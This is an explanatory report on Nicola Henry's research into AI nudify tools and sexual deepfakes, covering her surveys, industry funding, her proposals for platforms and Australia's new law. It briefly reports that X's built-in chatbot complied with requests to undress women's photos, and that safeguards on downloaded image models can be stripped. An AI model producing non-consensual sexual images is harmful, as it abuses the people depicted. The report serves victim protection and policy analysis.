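# Nicola Henry on nudify apps and AI-generated sexual deepfakes

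## Nicola Henry's work and how nudify tools operate

Nicola Henry is a socio-legal scholar at RMIT University in Melbourne who studies sexual violence, especially abuse involving nude or sexual images. Much of her recent work concerns AI. A nudify tool is an app, website or chatbot that uses AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. These tools let almost anyone commit a kind of abuse that used to take technical skill. Henry surveys the public to find out how many people this abuse affects. She also argues in newspapers, talks and articles about what governments, technology companies and schools should do.

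Henry completed a doctorate in criminology at the University of Melbourne in 2005 and taught at La Trobe University from 2007 to 2017. She published her first book, *War and Rape*, in 2011 and turned to sexual violence committed through technology in 2013. According to her RMIT University profile, she has researched gender-based violence for over 25 years. She became a professor at RMIT in 2021. That year, she and five co-authors (Clare McGlynn, Asher Flynn, Kelly Johnson, Anastasia Powell and Adrian Scott) published the book *Image-Based Sexual Abuse*.

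She also works with the regulator and technology companies she writes about. She sits on the expert advisory group of the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, which can have abusive images taken down and seek civil penalties. She advised the regulator on its web portal for image-based abuse. She has also advised companies including Meta, TikTok and Google, and Google has funded some of her surveys.

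### From "revenge porn" to AI-IBSA

Henry and her colleagues wanted to replace the phrase "revenge porn" because revenge is only one motive for this abuse. In RMIT University's *Research tackles image-based abuse and instigates legislative reform*, she gives the example of a violent partner who uses intimate pictures for blackmail or control.

Another objection is to the word "porn". McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, advise lawmakers to replace "deepfake porn" with "sexually explicit deepfakes" or "sexual digital forgeries", and to describe the conduct as deepfake sexual abuse. Henry is less strict and still puts "deepfake pornography" in quotation marks beside her own term, presumably because it is the phrase people know.

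Her preferred term, image-based sexual abuse, covers taking, creating or sharing a nude or sexual image of someone without consent, or threatening to share one. RMIT University credits Henry's team with introducing the shorter "image-based abuse". Henry and her co-authors have cited a 2017 article by McGlynn, Erika Rackley and Ruth Houghton for the definition of "image-based sexual abuse".

In *AI Tech Abuse*, a talk she gave on 4 February, Henry (2026) defined AI-generated image-based sexual abuse (AI-IBSA) as the non-consensual creation or sharing of synthetic nude or sexual images, including threats to share them. Because the definition covers creation alone, a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague has committed AI-IBSA even if nobody else ever sees it.

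Threatening to share an intimate image is also abuse, and AI has made such threats easier to issue. In *AI-Generated Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, a 2024 workshop paper, Henry and the Google researchers Umbach and Shelby point out that extortionists no longer have to coerce a victim into sending a real intimate picture, because they can fabricate one.

Other researchers use different definitions, which matters when comparing their figures with Henry's. Umbach and colleagues place AI-IBSA within a wider class, non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery, which also includes collages and ordinary photo editing. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper on the technologies behind these images, includes threats only when the person making them wants money. Henry's definition has no such limit, so it also covers a partner who threatens to post a fake to stop someone leaving.

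### Three kinds of tool

In her February talk, Henry sorted the technology into three groups, the first of which is nudify tools and chatbots. The user supplies an everyday photo of a clothed person and, for a chatbot, a typed request. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024), which opened a lawsuit against the operators of nudify sites, describes in general terms how the model then identifies the clothing and the body, keeps the face, and replaces the clothed body with a nude one. The result is a still image that looks like a photograph.

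A nudify tool's model has learned from a huge number of pictures what bodies tend to look like, and it uses this to generate a plausible nude body. The result contains no information about what was under the person's clothes. In *Australia set to ban 'nudify' apps. How will it work?*, a September 2025 article, Henry described it as what the AI "thinks" the person would look like naked. This doesn't help the person in the picture if viewers can't tell that the body is fake.

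With a chatbot, users don't need to look for a special website. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies online harms, searched the social network X for posts asking its built-in chatbot to change a woman's clothes or appearance. ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports over 428,000 such posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026, typically comments under pictures that women had shared themselves. This figure counts requests rather than finished images. After a public backlash, the chatbot's developer added safeguards in mid-January and the chatbot appears to have stopped complying, but users still posted more than 15,000 such requests in March.

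The second group is deepfake generators. The user supplies photos, video or audio of the target and, for a face swap, the footage in which the face will appear. The system fits the target's face or voice to that material and adjusts expression and movement to match. The result is a picture, video or sound clip in which the target appears to do or say things they never did or said. A sexual face swap therefore uses images of two people, the target and the performer whose body is shown.

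Generative AI makes up Henry's third group. The user types a description or uploads reference images, and the system generates a new sexual image in the likeness of a real person. Users can also adapt a general model to a particular person with a handful of photos and then share the adapted version. ISD cites research that found nearly 35,000 such models available for public download since late 2022.

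Henry's groups overlap because they are based more on what users do than on how the software works. According to ISD, nudify sites typically run on general-purpose image generators that anyone can download. The San Francisco City Attorney describes the same process, in which developers released image models openly, other people retrained them on pornography, and site owners added a simple upload page. Older copies keep circulating even if the original developer later adds safeguards, and shutting down a website does not remove the model it used.

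### What changed after 2017

In late 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" shared pornographic videos edited to show the faces of film actresses. Making one required some familiarity with software, a computer with a good graphics card, hours or days of processing for each new face, and a large collection of pictures showing that face from many angles. Actresses suited the method because many pictures of them were already online.

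None of those requirements still applies. Most of the tools that ISD examined need only one uploaded picture, whether they produce a simple face swap or a full video. The user needs no skill beyond uploading it. The operators the San Francisco City Attorney sued advertised results "in seconds" or "in a few clicks". Most services give away a few images and then charge, sometimes as little as a dollar a picture.

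Operators impose few other restrictions. Of the 163 sites that ISD could reach from the United Kingdom, two verified that users were adults, 61 asked users to click "yes" to confirm it, and 100 did not ask. Several sites told users to get consent from the person in the photo, but the San Francisco City Attorney alleged that these sites accepted any image without any checks.

The pool of possible targets has therefore grown from people with hours of public footage in 2017 to anyone with a photo online, including classmates, colleagues and former partners. The person making the image no longer has to be an enthusiast.

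### The harms

Henry lists the harms as bullying, harassment, distress, anxiety, reputational damage and self-harm. In earlier research, she and her colleagues interviewed 75 victims of image-based abuse in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and found that it could lead to depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. (Henry generally calls such victims "victim-survivors".) Umbach and colleagues add damage to careers and a reluctance to deal with other people, online or off.

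Most of this evidence comes from image-based abuse in general and applies to AI images partly by analogy. Henry's latest survey provided more direct evidence in November 2026. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reported that almost 87% of victim-survivors in the survey named at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or finances.

Some people never find out that someone has made a sexual deepfake of them. For this reason, Henry told The Queenslander in *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026), the true scale may be greater than her survey found. A victim who doesn't know about an image can't be distressed by it, but it can still damage her reputation. Colleagues may pass it around, and she may lose their respect, or a job, without learning why. An image its maker has kept private can also surface years later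 or be used to threaten her.

Henry's definition of abuse depends on whether the person depicted consented, not on what happens afterwards. It therefore includes an image that its maker looks at alone and then deletes. This is a hard case because someone who thinks harm requires a consequence would say that nothing happened to the person depicted.

### How large the trade is

One of the two sets of figures Henry has cited is that 16 nudify websites drew more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. It comes from the San Francisco City Attorney's lawsuit against the sites. *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024) describes them as 16 of the most-visited sites of their kind. The complaint gives a figure for each site, ranging from about 134,000 to over 32 million, and these add up to roughly 220 million. The five busiest sites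 account for more than half. The total mixes slightly different measures, since the complaint mostly counts "visits" but gives "views" or "visitors" for a few sites. Because the sites were picked for their popularity, their traffic is a poor guide to that of a typical nudify site.

Henry's other figures come from *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, a July 2025 study of 85 sites published in Indicator, which covers digital deception. Lakatos, the lead author, and a colleague reviewed the sites by hand and drew further data from outside analytics services. Henry reports that the sites had a combined average of 18.5 million visitors over the preceding six months, which probably means 18.5 million a month. Eighteen of the sites made between US$2.6 million and $18.4 million in that half-year.

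The top of that revenue range is seven times the bottom. Indicator advertised an industry worth "up to $36 million a year", which is about double the top figure. If Indicator calculated it that way, it used the most generous assumption, though it may also have left out whatever the other 67 sites earned. Lakatos and his colleague believed theirs was the first estimate of the trade's turnover, and it is safest to treat it as a rough order of magnitude.

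More recently, ISD found 181 sites with a combined 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, more than twice the 2025 figure. But the number of sites counted had also more than doubled, and the average per site was about 220,000 visitors a month in both studies. ISD also used broader criteria, which included face-swap sites and general image editors that lacked safeguards.

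Traffic to the busiest nudify sites shows how much the web matters to the trade. According to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, ten leading sites that Indicator tracks received just over 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4% in six months. ISD's top ten drew 161 million in three months, or more than 50 million a month. A fivefold gap in so short a time probably owes more to differences in what each group counted than to growth. The trade is clearly large and has survived lawsuits and platform bans, but its growth rate is much less certain.

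These figures don't measure the number of victims. ISD's traffic data are modelled estimates, and they may count one person many times if that person returns to a site or uses several. Some visitors make no images, while others make dozens of the same woman. Investigators can't trace the images back to a website either, because they carry no identifying marks, as San Francisco's chief deputy city attorney, Yvonne Meré, explained in the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). Website traffic also excludes images that people make with messaging-app bots or with models on their own computers. Researchers therefore have to ask people whether they have been targeted.

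### Henry's main public statements

- February 2024: a paper on her ten-country survey, *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, with Rebecca Umbach, Gemma Beard and Colleen Berryessa.
- 2024: the workshop paper with Umbach and Renee Shelby on AI-IBSA.
- 12 June 2024: an article of advice for people targeted with fake sexual images, drawing on the ten-country survey, which The Conversation lists under *Articles on Deepfakes*.
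- September 2025: her article on Australia's planned ban on nudify tools, also in The Conversation.
- 4 February 2026: the talk *AI Tech Abuse*.
- 4 November 2026: comments on her new three-country survey, which Xinhua reported the same day.
- 10 November 2026: remarks in The Queenslander on Australia's proposed digital duty of care, a legal duty on online services to prevent foreseeable harm.

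## What her surveys found about victims, perpetrators and public attitudes

Henry helped run two large online surveys that asked adults about AI-generated sexual images. In the first, from 2023, 2.2% of respondents across ten countries said someone had targeted them with a sexual deepfake video. In the second, which covered three countries and led to three papers in 2026, about 7% said someone had made, shared or threatened to share an AI-generated sexual image of them. The two surveys counted different things, so these figures don't show that the abuse has tripled.

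### The 2023 survey

The polling firm YouGov ran the first survey in May and June 2023 for Henry, Rebecca Umbach of Google and two other researchers. It questioned 16,693 adults, at least 1,600 in each of Australia, Belgium, Denmark, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Spain and the United States.

Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, break the 2.2% down by type of abuse. Of all respondents, 1.2% said someone had created a sexual deepfake of them, 1.3% said someone had posted or sent one, and 1.2% said someone had threatened to do so. Some people had experienced more than one of these. At least one such act was admitted by 1.8% of respondents, with 1.0% saying they had created a deepfake, 1.0% that they had threatened to share one and 0.7% that they had shared one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2.2%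 as the share of people who said someone had generated such images of them, but the figure for creation alone is 1.2%.

To reach the 2.2%, the researchers asked people who reported abuse involving digitally altered images whether the material included a video, and then whether that video was a deepfake. They counted only people who answered "yes" to the last question. A woman whose colleague had put her photo through a nudify tool would therefore not be counted, because these tools mostly make still images. The researchers also left out people who weren't sure whether a video was a deepfake, and they acknowledge that this may have made their estimate too low.

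Australia had the highest rate of victims, at 3.7%, followed by South Korea (3.1%), Mexico (2.9%) and the United States (2.3%). Belgium had the lowest, at 0.7%. The United States had the highest rate of self-reported perpetrators, at 2.6%, followed by Australia at 2.4%. The exact order of countries may not be reliable.

The Australian figure comes from about 60 people, and its margin of error (2.8% to 4.7%) overlaps with those of the next three countries. Australia and South Korea both had high rates even though they had relevant laws, which Umbach and colleagues took as a sign that laws alone don't stop the abuse. But one survey can't show what the rates would have been without those laws.

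People also choose whether to join an online panel and whether to finish a questionnaire about sexual abuse. In South Korea, 15% of respondents described themselves as bisexual, compared with 3% to 7% in the other countries. Umbach and colleagues suggest that the people who stayed in the South Korean sample may differ from those who left. They warn that victims may have opted out because of what had happened to them, which would make the abuse look rarer than it is.

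### The second survey

For the second survey, the market research company Sago recruited 7,231 adults from its online panels, about 2,400 each in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* that the researchers chose these countries because of evidence that they had high traffic to "deepfake porn", so the results may overstate the problem elsewhere. RMIT University's page on the project dates it to 2024, which suggests that people answered before the surge in requests to X's chatbot in late 2025.

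This time the researchers counted still images as well as videos. The victim rate was 7% overall and 7.7% in Australia. The Queenslander reported higher rates among younger people, people with disabilities and people from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds. Almost 87% of victims reported some effect, but that figure does not distinguish between a brief upset and the loss of a job.

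In the paper on perpetrators, 3.2% of respondents had created, shared or threatened to share AI-generated sexual images of another adult without consent. A further 1.4% had done the same with altered images but reported no use of AI, and 0.5% weren't sure whether AI was involved. Another 0.3% had threatened to share altered images that didn't exist.

The 3.2% hides large differences between countries. The rate was 6.1% in the United Kingdom, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States. Since the three samples were about the same size, a plain average would be 4.1%. Weighting by population gives a different answer. The United States has about 78% of the three countries' combined population, the United Kingdom 16% and Australia 6%:

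(0.78 × 2.6%) + (0.16 × 6.1%) + (0.06 × 3.5%) ≈ 3.2%

Hedrih doesn't mention weighting, but this calculation matches the published figure, and the team pooled its 2023 results in the same way. A plain average of the ten perpetration rates from 2023 would be 1.1%, not 1.8%. The 3.2% is therefore mostly an American figure and doesn't show that the British rate was more than twice the American one. The same probably applies to the 7%.

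People who had created images most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off. Those who had shared them most often said it was for fun or as a joke. Malicious motives were less common, but 22% of creators and 26% of sharers said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation, and 12% of creators and 20% of sharers said they wanted money. The most common targets were current or former sexual partners. These percentages come from roughly 300 people who were willing to admit to the abuse, and some may have said they were joking when they meant to frighten an ex-partner.

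Many more people view AI-generated sexual images than make them. About 18% of respondents (29% of men and 8% of women) had deliberately viewed such images of celebrities, influencers or ordinary people. Curiosity was the main reason, followed by sexual gratification and amusement. Men were more likely to say the images amused or aroused them, while women were more likely to feel empathy for the person shown or disgust at the images' creators.

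### Why 2.2% and 7% do not measure growth

The two surveys differ in nearly every respect that affects the victim rate:

| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Images counted | Deepfake videos | AI-generated photos and videos |
| Countries | Ten | Three, chosen for high traffic |
| Panel | YouGov | Sago |
| Period covered | Since age 18 | Since age 18 |
| Victims | 2.2% | About 7% |
| Perpetrators | 1.8% | 3.2% |

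Counting photos would have raised the victim rate even if people had made no more images than before. Dropping countries such as Belgium, Denmark and Poland, where 1% or fewer of respondents reported abuse in 2023, would also have raised it.

Comparing only the countries that appear in both surveys removes one of these problems. In Australia, the victim rate rose from 3.7% to 7.7% and the perpetrator rate from 2.4% to 3.5%. In the United States, the perpetrator rate was 2.6% both times, although the second survey covered more kinds of image. Differences between the panels and questions probably account for at least part of the contrast between the two countries.

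The viewing figures have a similar problem. In 2023, 6.2% of respondents had viewed celebrity deepfakes and 2.9% had viewed deepfakes of ordinary people. But the researchers put those questions only to the 28% who already knew at least a little about deepfake pornography, so the figures leave out anyone who had watched such videos without knowing much about them.

Both surveys also asked respondents about everything that had happened since they turned 18. That total can rise even when the number of new cases each year is falling. To measure growth, researchers would need to survey similar samples in the same countries at least twice, asking the same questions about the past 12 months each time.

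The abuse may still have grown, but Henry's surveys don't show by how much. The tools have become cheaper and easier to use, and Umbach and colleagues expected rates to rise.

### Men report more abuse, women report worse effects

Surprisingly, men were more likely than women to report being victims in the second survey (10.2% compared with 3.8%, according to Xinhua). The sample was about half women, so men made up roughly seven in ten of the self-reported victims.

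The 2023 survey also found that men were 2.23 times as likely as women to say someone had created a sexual deepfake of them, and 1.91 times as likely to say someone had threatened to share one. Men were also 2.64 times as likely to have made such a threat. (The paper's text swaps the two ratios for threats; these follow its table.) For sharing, the differences between men and women were small enough to be due to chance. A separate survey of Australians aged 16 to 18 also found boys more likely to be targets when AI was involved, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026).

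Yet studies of the images themselves find that they mostly show women. Umbach and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were sexualised images of actresses and female musicians. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery overwhelmingly targets women and girls. In a review of research on deepfake pornography, Döring and Le (2026) report that most victims who post about it on social media are women.

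These findings can be compatible, because one is based on a count of videos and the other on a count of people. A thousand videos of one actress still show only one person. In trying to explain the 2023 result, Umbach and colleagues also pointed out that famous women are less likely than other people to take part in a survey, so the most heavily targeted group may be missing from it.

Their other explanation was sexual extortion, in which someone threatens to release intimate images unless the victim pays or complies. An extortionist may never post the image, so researchers who search the web won't find it. RMIT University's *One in seven adults have experienced someone threaten to share their intimate images* reports that 14.5% of respondents to the 2023 survey said they had received such a threat. Men were slightly more likely than women to report this, and Henry suggested that scammers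 often target young men.

Extortion may explain part of the gap between men and women, but probably not all of it. If it did, the gap should be widest for threats. In 2023 it was about as wide for the creation of images, although the numbers are small and people who receive a threat usually learn of the image at the same time.

One of several other untested explanations is that men are more likely to find out. A man will probably see a fake nude that his friends make of him as a joke, but a woman may never learn of one that a colleague makes for his own gratification. The paper on perpetrators offers some support for this. People who shared images most often called it a joke, and more of them had shared images of men (56%) than of women (41%). But those answers come from the same panel, so any faults in the panel would affect them too.

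Careless or false answers are another possibility, and they matter more when the thing measured is rare. If 2% of people were real victims and another 2% ticked "yes" without reading properly, the survey would show a rate of 4%. If men did this more often than women, it would create a gender gap or widen a real one. YouGov screened out bots and people who answered too fast, but such checks don't catch everyone. In one result from 2023, 85.2% of people who admitted threatening to share intimate images also said they had been victims. Henry attributes this to retaliation, which may well be right, but people who tick "yes" to everything would produce the same pattern.

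Women who had suffered badly may also have been more likely to avoid the survey or choose "prefer not to say". Researchers could test some of these ideas by asking victims how they found out about the image, who made it and whether they thought it was a joke at the time.

Women in the second survey reported more negative reactions than men did, including fear for their safety and effects on their mental and physical health. Döring and Le attribute this kind of difference to sexual double standards, under which people judge a woman more harshly than a man for a sexual image, even a fabricated one, so it damages her reputation more. Another possible explanation is that women tend to learn of an image only when someone uses it against them, which would make the cases they report worse on average than those men report.

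The surveys are good evidence that many men experience this abuse, which public discussion tends to overlook, but they only weakly support the claim that men are its main targets.

### What the public thinks

In 2023, respondents rated whether various acts should be crimes, on a scale from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely), with 0 for "not sure". They drew clear distinctions between the acts:

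- Sharing deepfake pornography of ordinary people scored 0.68 points higher than viewing it.
- Secretly filming or photographing someone scored 0.56 points higher than making a deepfake of them.
- Paying someone else to make a deepfake scored 0.33 points higher than making it oneself. The researchers suggest that going to such lengths looks more malicious.
- Sharing real intimate images without consent scored 0.27 points higher than sharing deepfakes.

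Whether the target was famous made almost no difference, about 0.03 points. Respondents' gender mattered more, as women rated every act involving deepfakes as more deserving of criminal punishment than men did, by 0.37 to 0.58 points. Few people of either sex thought that victims were overreacting. When asked whether people "shouldn't get upset" about a fake video made without their permission, respondents in every country averaged between 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

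Only 28% of respondents knew at least a little about deepfake pornography before the survey described it to them, and in France 55% had never heard of it. Some of the survey answers are first reactions to a short description and may change as people learn more.

Respondents to the 2023 survey could also write down their thoughts, and about 1,300 gave a relevant answer. The researchers sorted these answers into themes and found that 43% condemned deepfake pornography, while only about 4% blamed victims. These percentages deserve little weight because the two researchers who coded the answers often disagreed about whether an answer belonged to a theme. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.135 to 0.225 across the four themes, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The ratings don't have this problem because respondents chose the numbers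 themselves.

The second survey used vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary cases that vary in certain details. *'It's still abuse'* (2026), which Henry, Beard and Given wrote with Umbach and Renee Shelby of Google, reports strong condemnation overall. But respondents judged images of an intimate partner more harshly than images of a celebrity, and images meant for distribution more harshly than images kept for personal use.

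The result about partners can be reconciled with the tiny celebrity gap from 2023. The earlier comparison was between celebrities and "ordinary people", who might be strangers, whereas a partner has broken someone's trust as well as violating their privacy. The questions also differed, and people can find one act worse than another and still want both to be crimes.

Henry's definition of abuse includes images that only the maker sees. Judging by the result about personal use, the public seems to agree with her that making such images is wrong, but to consider it less serious than sharing them.

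### Google's role in the research

Google paid for much of this work, and its staff helped carry it out. RMIT University says Henry received two Google grants. The first led to the sextortion paper based on the 2023 survey, and the second was for research on AI-generated intimate images. Umbach was the lead author of the 2024 paper and of the 2026 paper on perpetrators, and Shelby co-wrote two of the 2026 papers. *Rebecca Umbach*, a Google Research staff profile, places Umbach in the company's trust and safety organisation.

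This is a conflict of interest, because Google has a stake in what people conclude about the responsibilities of search engines, app stores and AI developers. The 2024 paper, for example, lists Google Search among the services that already had a policy on fake sexual images. RMIT University's project page lists Google as a funder and research partner, and doesn't describe any arrangements to protect the researchers' independence. RMIT's ethics committee approved the 2023 survey, but the safeguards the paper describes, such as letting people skip questions and directing them to support services, protect respondents and don't limit a funder's influence.

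There is no sign that Google altered any results, and the findings are not convenient for the technology industry. In the November 2026 paper, Henry called on technology companies to do more to prevent the abuse. The collaboration also has practical benefits. Umbach and colleagues credit Umbach's earlier research with changes at Google that made it easier for victims to report images. If the funding had an effect, it was more likely on the researchers' choice of questions than on the percentages. An independent team could check the percentages by repeating the survey with another panel, which would also help show whether the gender gap is real.

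## Her proposals for developers, app stores and platforms

Henry wants technology companies to prevent AI-generated image-based sexual abuse as well as respond to it. Her fullest list of measures is in her September 2025 article on Australia's planned ban on nudify tools. These tools reach users through other companies, including image-model developers, app stores, web hosts, advertising networks and search engines. Each of these companies can make the tools harder to build, find or use, but none can stop them alone.

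### Safeguards in image models

Henry asks companies to add guardrails that stop deepfake generators from producing certain images. A developer can leave sexual pictures out of the training data, program the system to refuse requests to undress someone, or scan each finished image and withhold any that show nudity.

Refusals and scans work best when the model runs on the developer's own computers, as Grok, the chatbot built into X, does, because every request then has to pass through those computers. eSafety wrote to X to ask how it safeguarded against people using Grok to make sexual images. Delaney (2026), in *No ID. No consent check. No questions*, reports that after a global backlash in January, X pledged to restrict users from altering photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Such a restriction can apply to every user at once, but the pledge alone doesn't show that Grok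 now refuses every such request.

Guardrails work badly when anyone can download the model. *Understanding nudify apps* (2025), by the child-protection organisation ICMEC Australia, explains that users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards within minutes. They can then attach a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on that adjusts the model for a narrow purpose such as making sexual images. Henry also acknowledges this problem.

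She also suggests watermarks and provenance indicators. A watermark is a pattern in the image, often invisible, and a provenance indicator is information attached to the file about its origin. Either could help a victim prove that a picture is fake. But someone running their own copy of a model has no reason to add them, and a screenshot doesn't keep the attached information. They also do little for a schoolgirl whose classmates know the picture is fake and share it anyway.

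### App stores

Henry has said less about app stores than about other companies. In an August 2024 article in The Conversation, she noted that most nudify apps were no longer in the app stores but some remained. A year later she wrote that the tools were still available there, and credited Apple and the chat service Discord with removing some apps and their developers' accounts. App stores don't appear in her 2025 list of further steps for companies. She seems to approve of the removals, but hasn't proposed a specific rule for the stores.

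Removing an app cuts off new downloads and takes away the respectability of an official store listing. But ICMEC Australia warns that a replacement can appear almost instantly with the same algorithm and a new name. Closing the developer's account as well slows this down, though the developer can open another account.

The Australian app stores had made some progress by September 2026. Delaney reported that searches for "nudify" and "undress" in the Apple and Google stores returned nothing, though apps with more innocent names may remain. The change also makes little difference to people who use websites instead. Delaney's outlet, Mamamia, tested one website with an AI-generated picture of a fictional woman, and it produced a full nude after the tester ticked a box confirming their age and permission to use the image.

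### Hosting, sign-on and advertising

Websites need suppliers too. Henry points out that nudify sites have relied on Google's sign-on system and on hosting or content delivery from Amazon and Cloudflare. The sign-on system lets visitors log in with an account they already have, while the other services store the site and deliver its pages quickly. Her article doesn't explicitly ask these companies to drop the sites, but it is hard to see what else preventing the abuse would mean for them. (Google, which has funded her surveys, is one of the companies she names.)

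An operator that loses a supplier is delayed and may lose some customers, who have to create a new account or find a new address. But it can move the site to a less scrupulous host.

Advertising brings in people who weren't looking for a nudify tool. Henry says the Hong Kong nudify company CrushAI ran more than 87,000 advertisements across Meta's platforms, in breach of Meta's rules on non-consensual intimate imagery. The rules were already strict enough, but Meta failed to enforce them. Henry suggests that companies share signals of suspicious activity, including attempts to advertise. If Meta caught a nudify company buying advertisements, other platforms could look out for the same buyer. An advertiser can get around this by changing its name or presenting the tool as an ordinary photo editor.

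### Search results and warnings

Search engines can lead people to the tools even without paid advertising. In August 2025, ICMEC Australia examined the top 20 results for "nudify apps" on a popular search engine and found that 70% encouraged people to use the apps, with words such as "free", "best" and "ethical" in the headlines.

Henry proposes restricting search results for nudify tools, blocking keywords such as "undress" or "nudify", and showing warnings, or "nudges", to people who search for related terms. Blocking the word "nudify" altogether would also block searches by parents who have just heard it from a school, or by victims looking for help. Demoting the tools' websites in search results would avoid most of that problem, and showing a warning would avoid all of it.

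In Henry's second survey, people who had made such images most often said they were experimenting or showing off. A warning that they were about to abuse someone would be easy to ignore, but it might stop some of them. It probably wouldn't stop someone set on ruining a former partner. A company could test the warning's effect by showing it to a random half of searchers and comparing how many from each half went on to a nudify site.

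### Once an image circulates

Henry's other measures apply after someone has made an image. She wants platforms to remove content faster, ban or suspend the accounts responsible, and share hashes, which are codes computed from images. When one platform confirms that an image is abusive, it can give the hash to other platforms, which compare it with the hashes of new uploads and block any match without needing to see the original image.

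Hashing works only on images that somebody has already found, and only on services that check uploads. Simple hashes fail if a single pixel changes. More tolerant ones can recognise a resized or slightly cropped copy, but heavier editing may defeat them. If a platform blocks an image, the abuser can use AI to make a new one of the same woman in seconds, and it will have a different hash. Hashes are therefore better at stopping a known picture from spreading than at protecting someone from a determined abuser.

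### Holding companies to account

Henry says it is important to hold technology companies accountable, and her article mentions two lawsuits against the businesses behind nudify tools. In 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites, seeking civil penalties and a court order against them. In 2025, Meta sued CrushAI over its advertisements.

The San Francisco suit treats the operators as responsible for what their product is built to do, even though users supply the photos. This is significant because some operators try to pass all responsibility to users through their terms. But a court order against one operator doesn't bind the many others.

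Meta's narrower suit seeks to hold an advertiser responsible for breaking Meta's rules, but does not address why Meta ran so many of the advertisements. Neither case targets the hosts, app stores or model developers whose services the tools use. Henry relies mainly on regulation to reach those companies.

### The choice in Australia

When Henry wrote her article, developing, hosting or promoting a nudify tool was not illegal in Australia. Politicians had proposed two ways to change that.

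Kate Chaney, an independent member of the federal parliament, introduced a bill in July 2025 that, according to Henry, would have made it an offence to download, access or supply a tool whose sole or dominant purpose was creating child sexual abuse material. ICMEC Australia, which worked with Chaney on the bill, says it also covered training a model or sharing a LoRA designed for that purpose. The Nightly's *Deepfake abuse app ban* gives the maximum sentence as 15 years in prison.

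This approach is attractive because police could act against someone who had the tool before they found any images. But the bill covered only tools made for abusing children. The operator of a site that advertises nudes of adult women could argue that producing those was its dominant purpose, even if the site also accepted photos of 15-year-olds.

The government did not take up Chaney's bill. It announced that it would restrict access to nudify tools and put the burden on technology companies, as part of a wider digital duty of care. This approach covers adults as well as children, and it can work without anyone identifying an anonymous user or operator. Henry didn't present the two approaches as rivals, and a country could use both by prosecuting people who build tools for child abuse and requiring search engines to stop listing nudify sites.

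Henry said that placing the onus on companies was important but that "it's not going to stop the problem". People can get around a national block with a VPN, which makes their connection appear to come from another country. They can find nudify chatbots in messaging apps and private forums without using a search engine or app store. They can also adapt an open-source model themselves. For these reasons she wanted education and support services alongside the ban.

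By November 2026 she was making a broader case, telling The Queenslander that the proposed duty of care was a chance to move from "responding to abuse after it happens" to requiring services to prevent foreseeable harm. The government's reasoning was similar. According to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*, an independent review had found that the existing focus on removing harmful material gave important protection but could no longer cope with the scale and complexity of online harm.

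This argument is particularly strong for sexual deepfakes because takedown depends on someone finding and reporting the image, and many victims never learn that one exists. Stopping a tool from making the image protects them too.

### What the new law does

Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026. Its two relevant parts start a year apart.

The first is a power over nudify tools. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that this power is already in effect. The eSafety Commissioner can now order the removal or blocking of an app or website if making fake nudes is its predominant purpose or use. The government's September draft, the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), set out how the notices would work:

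- The Commissioner must have reasonable grounds to believe that the tool meets the test of predominant design or use.
- The notice goes to an app store or search engine, which may have to remove the app, links to it, advertising for it or information about it.
- The company has 24 hours to comply, unless the Commissioner allows longer, and faces a civil penalty if it could have complied but didn't.
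- The Administrative Review Tribunal can review the Commissioner's decision.

Under the same draft, once the Commissioner had issued a removal notice for an intimate image, they could also order a search engine to stop linking to it.

Australia's "ban" is therefore mainly a power to block ways of reaching the tools. The notices in the draft did not cover web hosts, sign-on services or social networks, so they would not have applied to CrushAI's advertisements on Meta's platforms. The final Act may go further, since Telecompaper mentions blocking notices as well as removal notices.

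The second part is the duty of care, which begins in late 2027. According to *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026), it will replace the industry codes and standards that online services follow now. Services will have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks and, according to *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026), produce written risk assessments every year. Henry suggested in 2025 that the government's plan might involve such assessments. The maximum fine is at least A$109 million and can reach 5% of a company's global revenue.

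The Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, also secured a right for individuals and groups to sue platforms that breach the duty. This could matter to victim-survivors, who often can't identify who made an image or who runs the site. They may be able to sue a large platform that promoted the tool, but they would have to persuade a court that it had breached its duty.

The European Union has banned nudification apps themselves, whereas the Australian notices are meant to stop other companies from helping people find them. The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, and began to apply on 2 December 2026. The EU's approach is clearer in principle, but its regulators will also have to deal with anonymous operators abroad and models that people run at home.

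### Does blocking reduce use?

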